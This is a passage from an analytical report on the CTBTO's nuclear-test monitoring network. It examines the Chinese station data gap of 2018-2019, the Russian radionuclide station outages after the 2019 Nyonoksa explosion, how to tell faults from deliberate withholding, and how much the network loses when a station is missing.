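The contract explanation accounts for the timing, since the data stopped after the test phase and returned in the month when the two sides agreed on terms. If China had cut off the stations to hide something at Lop Nur, it would be a strange coincidence that the need to hide it ended just as the contracts were ready. Liang recalls that the United States said in 2019 that China had probably carried out several "nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", a year that overlaps with the gap. But the only test that the United States later dated, to June 2020, would have come ten months after the data resumed.

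However, a missing contract does not explain why the stations had to stop sending data. The instruments worked, and some of the data links had been in use since 2014. An operator without a contract may not get paid, but it can still keep the equipment running and the data link open during negotiations. Many institutes would do so for at least a few weeks, and this gap lasted more than a year.

The pattern across the stations is also hard to explain as an administrative lapse. Four institutions ran them: disease-control centres in Gansu and Beijing, a radiation monitoring centre in Guangdong, and the Institute of Geophysics. RN21 was certified in December 2016, a year before RN20. If each station had stopped when its own test phase ended, RN21 should have stopped well before the others. According to the spokeswoman, all of the certified stations stopped in 2018 and all five resumed once the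 talks were over. That looks much more like one decision made above the operators' level, or one package of contracts that the government wanted settled together.

The word "blocking" fits this pattern well, since it implies that someone in authority chose to withhold the data. "Frequently" is harder to justify, because American officials described only one long interruption in any detail, the one that ended in August 2019. They may have been counting shorter breaks during the test phase, or the years before 2014 when China sent nothing.

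Both accounts can therefore be true. China could have held back its data, as the State Department said, because it had not yet agreed to the contracts, as the CTBTO said. The accounts conflict only if "blocking" also implies that China wanted to conceal a test, and the evidence for that motive is thin. *Decoding the Latest U.S. Report on Arms Control*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, found "nothing dispositive" in what was publicly known about Lop Nur.

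Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, a group that campaigns for the treaty, took the CTBTO's side. In *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*, Kimball (2020) called the interruptions part of the normal process of certifying stations. This goes further than the spokeswoman he quotes, who said only that negotiations had caused the gap. Certification is supposed to establish that a station delivers its data without interruption, so a year without data immediately afterwards is at the very least a bad outcome.

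A more innocent explanation is that Chinese institutes may have needed a valid contract to send measurements abroad lawfully, particularly in a programme under military supervision. The operators would have had to stop sending data when the testing contracts ran out, whether or not anyone in Beijing was seeking an advantage. This would explain why all five stations were silent, though not why it took so long to agree on new contracts. The American suspicion would be more reasonable if the negotiators disagreed about who could see the data, or when, than if they were haggling over maintenance fees.

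Bargaining seems the most likely explanation. China allowed the data to stop and did not restore them until it had terms it could accept. It took little legal risk because it had no facility agreement and the treaty was not in force.

*U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) notes that the State Department's next annual report still cited Lop Nur and a lack of transparency but no longer mentioned interference with station data. This was not necessarily a retraction, because the new report covered 2020 and the spokeswoman's account suggests that there was little left to complain about by then. China's public reply in 2020 was general. A foreign ministry spokesman said that China supported the treaty and had made important contributions to the Preparatory Commission's work.

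### China since 2019

The return of the data did not bring a new round of certifications. IS16, the infrasound station at Kunming, became the sixth Chinese station to be certified in 2025. Zerbo had attended a ceremony to mark its installation about twelve years earlier, in August 2013.

On 24 October 2025 his successor, Robert Floyd, presented the certificate for IS16 in China. On the same visit, he and Sun Xiaobo, head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, launched the certification process for two auxiliary seismic stations, AS22 at Sheshan and AS23 in Xi'an, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry* (2025). Floyd praised China for "actively advancing" certification. In 2026, CTBTO's *Country Profiles* still listed both stations as installed but not yet certified, along with the auxiliary stations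 at Baijiatuan and Kunming.

Thirty years after China signed the treaty, six of its twelve facilities are certified. Four are built but not yet certified, one is under construction, and the laboratory is only planned.

The four stations awaiting certification are all auxiliary, so the host pays their ordinary running costs. Certification would therefore leave China with a continuing obligation and a modest bill. The money can hardly matter to the Chinese government, but it may matter to the institutes that run the stations. The secretariat has little to offer the institutes in return and already gets continuous data from China's two primary seismic stations, so neither side has much reason to hurry.

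China's day-to-day cooperation continues even without a facility agreement. In 2025, maintenance or repair visits took place at RN21 in Lanzhou and RN22 in Guangzhou. Since 2019, China therefore seems to have cooperated where it chose to and moved slowly on the rest, rather than opposed the network as a whole.

### Missing stations in other countries

China accounts for only five of the 28 stations that were not certified at the end of 2025. The others are uncertified for different reasons, which fall roughly into refusal, bargaining, incapacity and logistics. These reasons are hard to tell apart from outside, and several can apply to the same station.

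India, which has not signed the treaty, is the clearest case of refusal. Four stations on the treaty's list have no agreed host or site, and they were almost certainly meant for India. They are a primary seismic station (PS20), an auxiliary seismic station (AS39), an infrasound station (IS28) and a radionuclide station (RN35), and the map in CTBTO's *Annual Report 2014* (2015) marks them "details to be determined". Stations are numbered in alphabetical order of country, and PS20 comes just before Iran's PS21 and AS39 just before Indonesia's AS40, where India would be.

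Pakistan is a host even though it has not signed the treaty, so India's absence from the network looks like a choice separate from its decision not to sign. India's four places seem very likely to be among the 13 stations on which work has not started, and if so, they make up almost a third of that group. Contract negotiators can do little about them, because there is no host to negotiate with.

Iran is harder to classify. It has a primary seismic station, PS21, near the village of Charan, northwest of Tehran. CTBTO's *Six more IMS stations certified* records that the secretariat certified it, so Iran had shown that it could build a station to the required standard and send reliable data from it. Yet in January 2014 Zerbo named Iran as an example of a country hosting "stations not sending data" (CTBTO, 2014). Incapacity is a fairly weak explanation for a host that has already met the standard,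 although equipment can break and spare parts can be hard to get. Refusal or bargaining seems more likely. In either case, certification had given the secretariat a working station but no lasting flow of data, as it would again in China four years later.

Egypt belonged to the same slow group. A draft of the Hiroshima Report (2014), an annual Japanese survey of countries' records on nuclear disarmament, found that work on stations in China, Egypt and Iran lagged behind work in other signatory states. All three are also among the states whose ratification the treaty still needs. This may not be a coincidence, since a government with doubts about the treaty has little reason to hurry work on its monitoring stations. But a ministry's shortage of money or engineers could also explain Egypt's slowness, and the finding does not show which explanation is right.

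Five stations, one primary seismic and four radionuclide, were under contract negotiation at the end of 2025. Some hosts may be holding out for better terms, while others may have slow legal departments. China's case suggests that a station can stay "under negotiation" for a long time.

Incapacity is easier to see at stations that already exist. When CTBTO trained the Chinese managers, it listed harsh climates, unreliable power supplies and extreme remoteness among the routine problems of running a station. A certified station must still deliver 98 percent of its data. Some hosts lack the technicians or money to keep that up, especially at auxiliary stations. A poor country may hesitate to finish a station for the same reasons. The secretariat can help such hosts with training and equipment, but neither would have restored China's data in 2018.

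Logistics is the least political cause of delay, and IS54 is the best example. The station is at Palmer Station, an American research base near the tip of the Antarctic Peninsula, about 700 miles from South America. A team from the University of Alaska Fairbanks, which operates 21 other stations in the network, built it in March 2026. The university's *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* reports that about eight tons of instruments and supplies, including 7,000 pounds of batteries, went to the Falkland Islands and then south on a polar cargo vessel. The team crossed the Drake Passage, one of the roughest stretches of sea in the world, in a 77-foot sailboat.

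The engineers had 20 days to install the station and finished on time. Because fuel is hard to deliver there, they chose solar panels and batteries, so the station had to run on half the power that others in the network use. Preparations had taken several years, but that doesn't explain most of the thirty years since the United States signed the treaty. The station was probably a low priority for much of that time.

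Once the equipment was in place, though, the process moved fairly quickly. Data began to reach Vienna in March, and the station was certified on 5 October, about seven months later. The university still called the process lengthy. In China, almost three years passed between the first data and the first certification. The comparison is rough, because the stations are of different types and the Alaskan team had far more experience with the procedure than the Chinese operators did. Still, seven months for a solar-powered station in Antarctica gives some idea of how long certification takes when the host wants it to succeed.

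## When data stop: telling a fault from a decision

A certified station can stop sending data because its power fails or a cable breaks, and occasionally, perhaps, because the host government doesn't want anyone to see the readings. In Vienna, these causes look the same at first, because the only immediate sign is the missing data.

### How much data a station owes

Data availability is the share of the data due from a station that reaches Vienna in usable form. Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations must reach 98 percent, so they can lose about a week of data a year. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, a seismology manual chapter written mostly by the organization's own staff, put the requirement for radionuclide stations at 95 percent, with no more than seven days of downtime in a row and 15 in a year. Fifteen days is about 4 percent of a year, so the annual limit is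 slightly stricter than the percentage. Stations that send data continuously should also deliver 97 percent of their data within five minutes of recording.

Since 2013 the secretariat has counted the quality of data as well as the quantity. It leaves out waveform data if the sensor gives no input or the signal never changes, according to *Operation of International Monitoring System Network*, a 2015 paper by Nikolova, Araujo and colleagues at the CTBTO. It counts a radionuclide measurement only after analysts in Vienna have reviewed and categorized it. The paper also gives the network's averages for 2014, the first full year after the change.

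| Station type | Required (percent) | Average in 2014 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 98 | 95.7 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 98 | 86.1 |
| Hydroacoustic | 98 | 88.8 |
| Infrasound | 98 | 97.7 |
| Radionuclide, particles | 95 | 83.0 |
| Radionuclide, noble gases | 95 | 75.1 |

No type of station met its requirement on average. Radionuclide stations lost 17 percent of their particle data, the equivalent of two months a year. Their record may have improved since. Hamani, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2019), in *Successes in Improving Data Availability to RN Station with Long Term Issues*, describe work on radionuclide stations that had had technical problems for years. Still, an outage at a single radionuclide station is ordinary and gives little reason for suspicion.

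The communications network's availability, meaning the share of time its links are working, was 96.6 percent in 2025. CTBTO uses this figure, which is easy to confuse with data availability, to check the contractor that runs the links. But the contractor cannot keep a link working at a site that has no electricity, or where engineers have shut down the equipment to replace it. Leaving out such sites raises the figure to 99.60 percent, so they accounted for about nine-tenths of the lost time.

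The higher figure is the fair one for judging the contractor, but it is a poor guide to how hosts behave, because the adjustment removes the kind of outage a government could cause by cutting the power to its own station.

### A cable that stayed broken for twelve years

Most outages have routine causes. In 2025 more than 130 stations received maintenance or technical support, and the secretariat made 18 urgent purchases for 14 stations that had failed or were at risk of failing. Ten of the 14 were radionuclide stations, in countries including Australia, Canada, Japan, China and Russia. Three auxiliary seismic stations, two in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan, resumed operation that year.

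The longest outage to end recently was at HA08, a hydroacoustic station at Diego Garcia, an atoll in the Indian Ocean. Two cables run out to sea from opposite sides of the island, so the land does not block sound from either direction, and each ends in three hydrophones. According to the U.S. Navy, the northwestern cable is 221 kilometres long and the southeastern one is 70. In March 2014 the longer cable failed about 190 kilometres from shore. The station had been running for 14 years, and the specification for such stations aims for 20 years between failures of underwater equipment.

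The southern hydrophones kept transmitting, but the network lost some of its coverage of the north central Indian Ocean. Repairing the cable required a seabed survey, a replacement section and a suitable ship. In 2025 the secretariat was still testing the cable from the shore, ordering the section and inspecting the candidate vessel. The repair took place in 2026 and gave the network full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time, according to CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*.

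The physical evidence showed that a broken cable caused the outage. Engineers had located the break, US Navy oceanographers surveyed the site, and half the station kept working. Without that evidence, a suspicious observer could have thought the outage was deliberate, because the United States operates the station and also has a military base on Diego Garcia. The fault lasted twelve years, so the length of an outage is evidently poor evidence of intent.

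### The Nyonoksa outages, day by day

On 8 August 2019, at 06:00 UTC, something exploded at Nyonoksa, a Russian weapons test site on the White Sea. Seismic instruments and an infrasound station at Bardufoss in northern Norway recorded the explosion. NORSAR's *New data sheds further light on description of incidents reported in North-Russia* concludes from the seismic data that it took place on the ground or in contact with it, for example on water. The University of Vienna's running log of the case, *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)*, reports that radiation in Severodvinsk, a city 25 kilometres to the east, rose from a normal 0.11 microsieverts per hour to about 2 around midday and returned to normal by 2 p.m.

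On 10 August Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, said five of its employees had died in an accident involving "isotopic power sources". American analysts thought Russia had been testing a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor. Radionuclide data could help show which account was right, because a reactor produces fission products and an isotope battery, which runs on natural radioactive decay, does not.

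The two radionuclide stations closest to the site, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting the same day. A CTBTO representative told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that a connection had failed. Two more stations, Zalesovo in southern Siberia and Bilibino in Russia's far northeast, stopped transmitting on 13 August.

The outages became widely known on 18 August, when Zerbo, who still headed the secretariat, posted a simulation of where the wind would have carried any radioactive material. The simulated plume reached Dubna at noon UTC on 10 August, Kirov at noon on 11 August and Zalesovo on the evening of 13 August. Zerbo wrote that the organization was dealing with "technical problems" at two stations. The next day the organization confirmed that four stations had gone offline. It also passed on the Russian operators' explanation, "communication and network issues".

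On 20 August Zerbo announced that Bilibino and Peleduy, a station in eastern Siberia that nobody had mentioned before, were working again and backfilling, or sending the data they had stored during the outage. He praised the operators' "excellent cooperation". That day Ryabkov made his claim that sending data was voluntary, and the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, told reporters that the agencies running the stations had surely done their job correctly. The Moscow Times (2019) reports that Peskov also said he had no precise information about whether or how the stations transmitted data. None of this flatly contradicts the operators' account, though a government with a simple network fault had no need to argue that it could stop sending data whenever it liked.

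A day later Dubna and Kirov were still disconnected, according to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast*. By then they had been disconnected for eleven days, and the requirements allow no more than seven in a row.

| Russian radionuclide station | Simulated arrival of the plume | Last sent data | Position around 21 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August | Silent |
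| Kirov | 11 August | 10 August | Silent |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August | No return announced |
| Bilibino | Off the map, perhaps 15–18 August | 13 August | Back, sending stored data |
| Peleduy | No date published | By 13 August | Back, sending stored data |
| Ussuriysk | Away from the plume | No interruption reported | Sending |
| Kamchatka | Away from the plume | No interruption reported | Sending |

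Five Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data, though some press reports said four. Russia had seven in operation, and Webb (2019), in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*, found that only two were sending data by 13 August. Meduza names those two as Ussuriysk and Kamchatka. Bushuev and Lasica (2019), in *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*, name the other five. The count of four comes from the CTBTO's statement of 19 August, which left out Peleduy. The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019) notes that the public learned of Peleduy's outage only when the station came back online.

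It is harder to establish whether the missing data ever reached Vienna. Zerbo's announcement shows that at least some of the data from Bilibino and Peleduy did, but it did not cover Dubna, Kirov or Zalesovo. RFE/RL noted that the CTBTO made no comment that day on the stations still missing. Meduza counted the station in the Altai region (Zalesovo) among those that had returned, but this looks like a mix-up with Bilibino. The public evidence from that August therefore shows late delivery from the two stations least likely to have sampled the plume early, but does not settle whether data ever arrived from the three that the plume should have reached first.

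A station can keep measuring after it stops transmitting. A radionuclide station draws air through a filter for 24 hours, leaves the filter for up to a day so that short-lived natural radioactivity decays, then measures it for at least 20 hours. The result is due within 72 hours. Air that passed through the filter at Dubna on 10 August would have produced a result on about 12 or 13 August, so the station stopped transmitting two or three days before any revealing result would have been ready. Anne Pellegrino, a researcher at the Middlebury Institute in California, told Bushuev and Lasica that the stations had probably kept recording.

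### How unlikely is it that five stations fail together?

Many observers found the number of outages suspicious in itself. Pollack (2019), in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, reports a calculation by Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a physicist at the same institute, who found it extraordinarily unlikely that five stations would independently stop sending data within days of each other. A simple version of the calculation shows why, and how much the result depends on assuming that the failures were independent.

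Suppose that each of the seven stations is down on 5 percent of days, which is about what the requirements allow, and that the stations fail independently. There are 35 ways to choose four stations out of seven, so the chance that exactly four are down on a given day is 35 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95³, or about 0.02 percent, which is one day in 15 years. For exactly five, the chance is 21 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95², or about 0.0006 percent, which is one day in 460 years.

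The result is very sensitive to the failure rate. Across the network, stations were down for particle data on an average of 17 percent of days in 2014. If Russia's stations failed at that rate, exactly five would be down together on 0.2 percent of days, or about one day every 16 months. That is about 350 times as often as the smaller figure, which assumes that Russia's stations performed much better than average.

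However, counting the days on which stations are down understates how odd August 2019 was, because stations with chronic faults can easily be down at the same time, whereas these stations went down within four days of each other. If each station is again down 5 percent of the time and a typical outage lasts a week, each has between two and three outages a year, and the chance that one begins in any given four-day period is about 3 percent. The chance that at least five of the seven stations begin an outage in the same period is about one in three million. Nobody published the exact date on which Peleduy stopped, and it may have failed earlier for an unrelated reason. Leaving it out reduces the count to four, but the chance that at least four of the seven begin an outage in the same period is still only about one in 50,000.

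The stations are therefore very unlikely to have failed independently. But this does not show that anybody switched them off, because a single fault can stop data from several stations that depend on the same equipment. Under Russia's facility agreement, station data travel over a Russian subnetwork and through the national data centre before reaching Vienna.

Suppose that five of the stations share one communications link that fails on one day in a thousand. All five will then be silent together on at least 0.1 percent of days, about 170 times as often as independent failures would produce the same result at the 5 percent rate. If such a link exists, nearly every five-station outage will come from it rather than from coincidence. The tiny probabilities above are therefore evidence against independent failures, but they support a shared fault and an order from Moscow equally.

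### What points to a decision

A single broken link explains the outages poorly. A fault in equipment that served every station should have cut off data from all seven, but two kept sending. Dubna and Kirov stopped three days before Zalesovo and Bilibino, and the stations did not all come back at the same time. This sequence would require at least two faults, or one fault that spread.

The reported outages were all at radionuclide stations, but a technical fault could explain that pattern. Coyne and colleagues explain that primary seismic and infrasound stations send data continuously, while radionuclide stations email their results daily. A mail server problem could therefore stop the radionuclide data without interrupting the seismic stream, though it would probably affect all the radionuclide stations that used the server.

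Which stations stayed online is more informative. There are 21 ways of choosing two stations out of seven, so if a fault had left two online at random, there was about a 5 percent chance that they would be the two away from the plume. Michael Schöppner, a risk scientist in Vienna, told Bushuev and Lasica that the stations that went offline were those in the path of air from Severodvinsk. But the two that stayed online, Ussuriysk and Kamchatka, are both on Russia's Pacific side and may well have shared a working link, so 5 percent is too low. Bilibino also does not fit the pattern neatly. It went offline even though it is thousands of kilometres from Nyonoksa and the simulated plume had not come near it by 13 August.

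If a fault disables several Russian stations once a year, which is a generous guess, the chance that one begins within five days of a particular accident is about 1.4 percent.

These figures can be combined, very roughly. Suppose an observer had beforehand put the chance that Russia would cut off the affected stations after an accident like this at one in ten. Suppose also that a shared fault had a one in three chance of leaving the right stations working, to allow for geography. Multiplying 1.4 percent by one third gives about 0.5 percent for the innocent explanation, against 10 percent for the deliberate one, so the odds are about 20 to 1 in favour of a decision. The inputs are guesses, and an observer who had put the chance of Russian interference at one in 200 would end up at even odds.

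Russia also had a plausible motive. Pollack suggests that it may have wanted to avoid embarrassment and alarm at home, or to keep other countries from learning how the engine worked. The Defence Ministry, which ran the stations, had also carried out the test, according to Meduza, so it had both a secret to protect and authority over the people who held the data. An unnamed source in the nuclear industry told a Russian news site that the stations may have gone silent to hide the isotopes, but the claim is anonymous and tentative, so it adds almost no evidence.

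By the end of August, Russia's own weather service had published a list of isotopes found in Severodvinsk, including strontium-91 and barium-140, which are fission products. This counts against secrecy as the motive, because a government determined to hide any sign of a reactor is unlikely to have published it. But the list left out the isotopes' proportions, which experts use to work out what kind of device was involved, so Russia could have decided to admit the fission while keeping the design secret.

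A decision to stop the data could also have had nothing to do with the test-ban organisation in Vienna. After a fatal accident with a secret weapon, the Defence Ministry might have restricted outgoing traffic across its networks, cutting off the monitoring stations as a side effect. The operators would then have been truthful in reporting a network problem. The data would still have stopped because of a host's decision, though a less cynical one.

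Deliberate withholding is the most likely explanation for Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo. The case is weaker for Bilibino and Peleduy, which were further away and resumed sending data within about a week.

### Evidence that would settle it

Much of the uncertainty comes from how little the public knows about the faults. A few records would reduce it more than any calculation could, and the secretariat probably already has some of them.

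Besides their measurements, radionuclide stations send reports on their own condition every two to six hours, including the power supply, air flow and detector temperature. If those reports kept arriving while the measurements stopped, the link was working and somebody or something had held back the measurements. If both stopped at the same moment, a power or network failure is more likely, although an order to disconnect the station would look the same.

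Connection logs would show which other stations used the same equipment. A router that failed on 10 August should have affected everything connected through it, and the fault should have left traces such as error messages, a replacement part or an invoice. Older records would show whether Dubna and Kirov had often gone down together in previous years. If they had, it would be much less remarkable that both stopped sending data in August 2019.

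Data that arrive late can also help distinguish a fault from a decision. After an ordinary network fault, a station should be able to deliver everything it stored, including data from the days of most interest. A host that wants to hide something can check the results first, release the harmless ones and withhold the rest. Bilibino and Peleduy sent data while the stations in the early path of the plume sent none, which would fit selective release and two repairs that took different amounts of time equally well. A complete set of results from Dubna for 10 to 13 August would be strong evidence against concealment, while a gap covering only those days would be strong evidence for it.

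The filters could be the best evidence. A laboratory in another country can remeasure a filter long after the station did, if the host has kept it and is willing to send it. But barium-140 has a half-life of about 13 days, so a filter measured a month late has lost four-fifths of it, and strontium-91 is gone within days. CTBTO's template for facility agreements requires hosts to keep data and samples for at least seven days, but Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data for longer than that.

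All of this depends on the host's cooperation, except for what Vienna has already received. The secretariat must also keep working with the same operators after the outage, which may be why Zerbo thanked them and spoke of technical problems.

### Silence and false data

A host state can withhold data, so that Vienna gets them late or not at all, or falsify them, so that they misrepresent what the station measured or should have measured. Both the suspicions about Russia in 2019 and the American complaint about China's gap in 2018 and 2019 concerned missing data.

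Data authentication protects against one kind of falsification, altering data after a station has signed them. Each station signs its data with a private cryptographic key, and the recipient checks the signature against a matching public key. The private key is stored in a tamper-resistant device that reports any attempt to interfere with it. The CTBTO runs the system that issues the keys. The newer format for continuous data also numbers each block, so the sender and receiver can tell which blocks have not arrived.

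A valid signature helps when governments disagree. In the dispute over June 2020, the signature makes it hard for either the United States or China to claim that somebody doctored the recording on its way from Kazakhstan to Vienna.

A signature on the data does not help when a station stops sending. It also cannot be used to verify what happened before the sensor recorded, because it covers the measurement and not the conditions in which the station made it. For those conditions, the network relies on physical security, inspections, comparison with other stations, and reports of the station's condition, which at seismic stations include whether the door or lid of the equipment vault is open.

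This limit matters most at manual radionuclide stations. A seismometer turns ground motion into numbers within moments, without human handling. At a manual radionuclide station, an operator changes the filter every day and prepares it for measurement, which a machine does at an automatic station. The signature at both kinds of station covers the detector's result, so staff in Vienna have to trust the manual station's operator to have changed and prepared the filter properly.

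Some checks reduce the need for trust. Sensors monitor the air flow and, at some stations, the position of the filter. Every quarter, according to *IMS Network QA/QC programme*, a randomly selected sample from each station goes to a radionuclide laboratory to be measured again. The secretariat compares the two results using beryllium-7, a radioactive isotope that occurs naturally in the air. The programme is mainly meant to catch poor calibration and careless handling, but it also prevents operators from knowing in advance which filter the laboratory will check.

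These checks probably make withholding data more attractive than falsifying them to a government with something to hide. False data would stay in the archive in Vienna under the station's digital signature, and any signatory could compare them years later with readings from a neighbouring country. An outage leaves much less to examine, and real faults are common enough that the government could blame one.

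## What the network loses when a station is missing

If a government switches off its own station, stations in other countries can partly make up for the loss, because seismic waves pass through the whole Earth, infrasound crosses continents, and wind carries radioactive gas over borders. The extent of this redundancy depends mainly on the size of the explosion and the distance to the next good instrument.

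### Six North Korean tests

North Korea never signed the treaty and hosts no monitoring station. According to Rudaw, Floyd told reporters in April 2026 that the network had nonetheless detected all six of the country's declared nuclear tests, including the smallest, in 2006.

The 2006 test had a seismic magnitude of 4.1 and a yield of less than a kiloton, or 1,000 tonnes of TNT. A second test, in 2009, reached magnitude 4.5. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a study for the US National Academies, describes both as clear explosions because their compressional waves were strong compared with their shear waves. The secretariat located the 2009 test within an area about 10 kilometres across. Monitors detected radioactive debris that leaked from the first test, but nobody detected any from the second.

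The network did this without data from China, North Korea's largest neighbour, whose stations sent no data to Vienna until 2014. Seismic waves that travel through the Earth's deep interior lose little strength between about 2,500 and 9,000 kilometres from their source, so stations far outside a large country can detect a sizeable explosion anywhere in it.

North Korea is a favourable case for monitoring. Several of the network's stations are within 1,200 kilometres, and a natural earthquake above magnitude 4 occurs there only once every few years. The government also announced each of the six known tests, and a count of declared tests leaves out any small, unannounced ones.

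North Korea may have conducted a small nuclear test on 12 May 2010. *Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence* used recordings from a regional network in northeast China to locate an event within 2 kilometres of the 2009 test site, and classified it as a small explosion. Seismic waves cannot show whether such an explosion was nuclear. The secretariat in Vienna does not supervise the Chinese instruments near the border that made the recordings.

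### What a nearby station adds

Small explosions are easier to detect with regional waves, which travel through the Earth's crust and upper mantle and reach stations within about 1,600 kilometres. They carry more high-frequency detail than waves that have crossed the deep interior. The National Research Council gave these approximate detection limits for an explosion in close contact with the surrounding rock:

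| Position of the stations | Smallest magnitude | Approximate yield |
|---|---|---|
| Spread around the world, mostly far away | 3.8 | 200 tonnes |
| Within about 1,600 kilometres | 2.8 | 20 tonnes |
| At the test site | 2.2 | 5 tonnes |

Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so a drop of one unit means ground motion ten times weaker. To turn magnitude into yield, seismologists use formulas fitted to past tests. For explosions below a kiloton at Lop Nur, the Council used

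m = 4.45 + log₁₀ Y,

where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. A 500-tonne explosion there would have a magnitude of about 4.15. In Nevada the rock transmits the waves less well, the constant is 4.05, and the same explosion would register about 3.75.

The Council's global figure is 200 tonnes. The CTBTO puts its capability at 500 tonnes, perhaps because a figure that has to hold everywhere must allow for rock that muffles the waves. The Council's numbers were also open to dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2012) notes that Jack Murphy, a seismologist who helped establish the yield formulas, wrote a paper criticizing the study on technical grounds soon after it appeared.

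Nearby stations also help analysts locate an event more accurately, especially if they surround it. In August 1997 a small event occurred in the Kara Sea, near Russia's test site on Novaya Zemlya, and the American press soon reported that it had explosive characteristics. The first estimates of its location were poor. Analysts then used data from mainland Norway, Finland and the Arctic island of Spitsbergen to place it under the sea, well away from the test site, and later work showed that it was an earthquake. The Council's seismologists concluded that analysts should not rely on stations that all lie in much the same direction from an event. Losing a station may therefore do the most harm when it was the only one on its side of the event.

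Nearby stations also make it easier to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes the rock outward in every direction, so the ground at every station first moves up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground first moves down. Distant stations typically record only upward first motion from earthquakes near Lop Nur, so first motion can't distinguish those earthquakes from explosions at that range. Urumqi, a Chinese station about 250 kilometres from Lop Nur, recorded a clear downward first motion for 7 of 20 events, which showed that those 7 were earthquakes.

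An event near Lop Nur in March 2003 shows that identifying a seismic event can depend on data from a nearby host state even when detecting it does not. Its magnitude was 4.3, which by the Council's formula corresponds to an explosion of about 700 tonnes, above the level at which the CTBTO promises detection. Analysts still found it hard to identify from distant recordings. Five separate techniques eventually showed that it was an earthquake, and one of them used the downward motion recorded at Urumqi. Urumqi is not among China's monitoring stations under the treaty, so the secretariat would have no claim to its data even if China met every obligation.

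### Why arrays are hard to replace

Many primary seismic stations are arrays, which are groups of sensors spread over several kilometres. A wave reaches the sensors at slightly different times, so analysts shift the recordings to line up a wave from a chosen direction, then add the recordings together.

Adding the recordings from nine sensors makes the signal nine times as large as at one sensor. The background noise differs from sensor to sensor and partly cancels, so it grows only threefold, by the square root of nine. The ratio of signal to noise therefore triples. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) gives the case of sixteen sensors, which should improve sensitivity fourfold. The real gain is somewhat smaller, partly because the recordings never line up perfectly.

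By the Council's formula, an array of nine sensors can detect an explosion about a third as large as a single sensor on the same spot could, a gain of about half a magnitude unit. Differences in when a wave reaches each sensor also show the direction it came from, so one array can give a rough location by itself. A host that disconnects an array therefore removes much more information than one that disconnects a single seismometer.

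### How much the loss of a station costs

The effect of losing a station depends on which stations remain. Four arrays in Norway, Finland and Spitsbergen, all outside Russia, monitor the Novaya Zemlya test site, and their detection limits can be used to estimate the effect there. Seismologists worked out these limits for 9 February 1998. The noisiest array could detect events at the site down to about magnitude 2.9, and the quietest, on Spitsbergen, down to 2.2. All four together could detect events down to 1.8.

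The Council's formula for Novaya Zemlya uses a constant of 4.3, so the arrays' combined detection limit corresponds to an explosion of about 3 tonnes. The limit would be 8 tonnes with only the Spitsbergen array and 40 tonnes with only the noisiest array. Even 40 tonnes is less than a tenth of the explosion size the CTBTO promises to detect worldwide. If Russia disconnected every station on its own territory, these arrays would still monitor its test site extremely well, provided that Norway and Finland kept them running.

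The test-ban network does not get the full benefit of the Spitsbergen array because it is only an auxiliary station. The data centre in Vienna uses the array's recordings only for events that other stations have already detected. A station can therefore be working, and its operator willing to share the data, without contributing to the first stage of the search.

Central Asia and other continental interiors have fewer stations to spare. According to Kitov, the completed network should have at least three primary stations within 20 degrees, or about 2,200 kilometres, of any point on the continents. The Council treats three stations as the usual minimum for detecting and locating an event. Where the plan provides exactly three, losing one leaves too few nearby stations to locate a small event in the usual way. More distant stations would still detect a larger event.

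The network has, in effect, already run without one large host. When the National Academies published their 2012 study, most seismic stations were operating, but China's were sending no data to Vienna. The study still found that the network had a 90 percent chance of detecting an ordinary underground explosion well below one kiloton anywhere in the world.

An explosion at these thresholds has only a one in ten chance of escaping notice, and a government planning a secret test would want better odds. For Novaya Zemlya, the Council estimated that a government willing to accept only a 10 percent chance of detection would have to make the explosion about 2.5 times smaller than the usual threshold. Losing a station shifts these odds but does not guarantee secrecy, because the government cannot be sure how much background noise there will be at the neighbouring stations that day.

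### The signal of 22 June 2020

The events that the United States calls a Chinese nuclear test were far smaller than any test North Korea has declared. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave their seismic magnitude as 2.75 in a talk in Washington on 17 February 2026. A signal of that size is about 25 times weaker than the one an ordinary 500-tonne explosion at Lop Nur would produce.

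Weitz, writing for the Hudson Institute, where Yeaw spoke, gives the American estimate of the yield as about 5 tonnes. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the Berlin research institute SWP, attributes an estimate of 10 tonnes to the State Department. NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tonnes, according to Osugi's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026).

The choice of formula could explain most of this spread. The Council's version for small explosions, which leans towards larger yields, converts magnitude 2.75 to 20 tonnes. The version fitted to larger past tests multiplies the logarithm of the yield by 0.75 and gives about 5 tonnes. If China muffled the explosion in a cavity, as Washington alleges, NORSAR's range would correspond to a device of roughly 60 to 600 tonnes.

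On 6 February 2026, the CTBTO said that later, more detailed analyses had still found nothing that looked like a nuclear test. Its second statement, on 17 February, described the two small events, and Osugi found it unclear why the CTBTO had not reported them at once. The two statements are compatible, since a real signal can be too weak to show what caused it. But a reader of the first statement could easily have thought that the network had recorded nothing.

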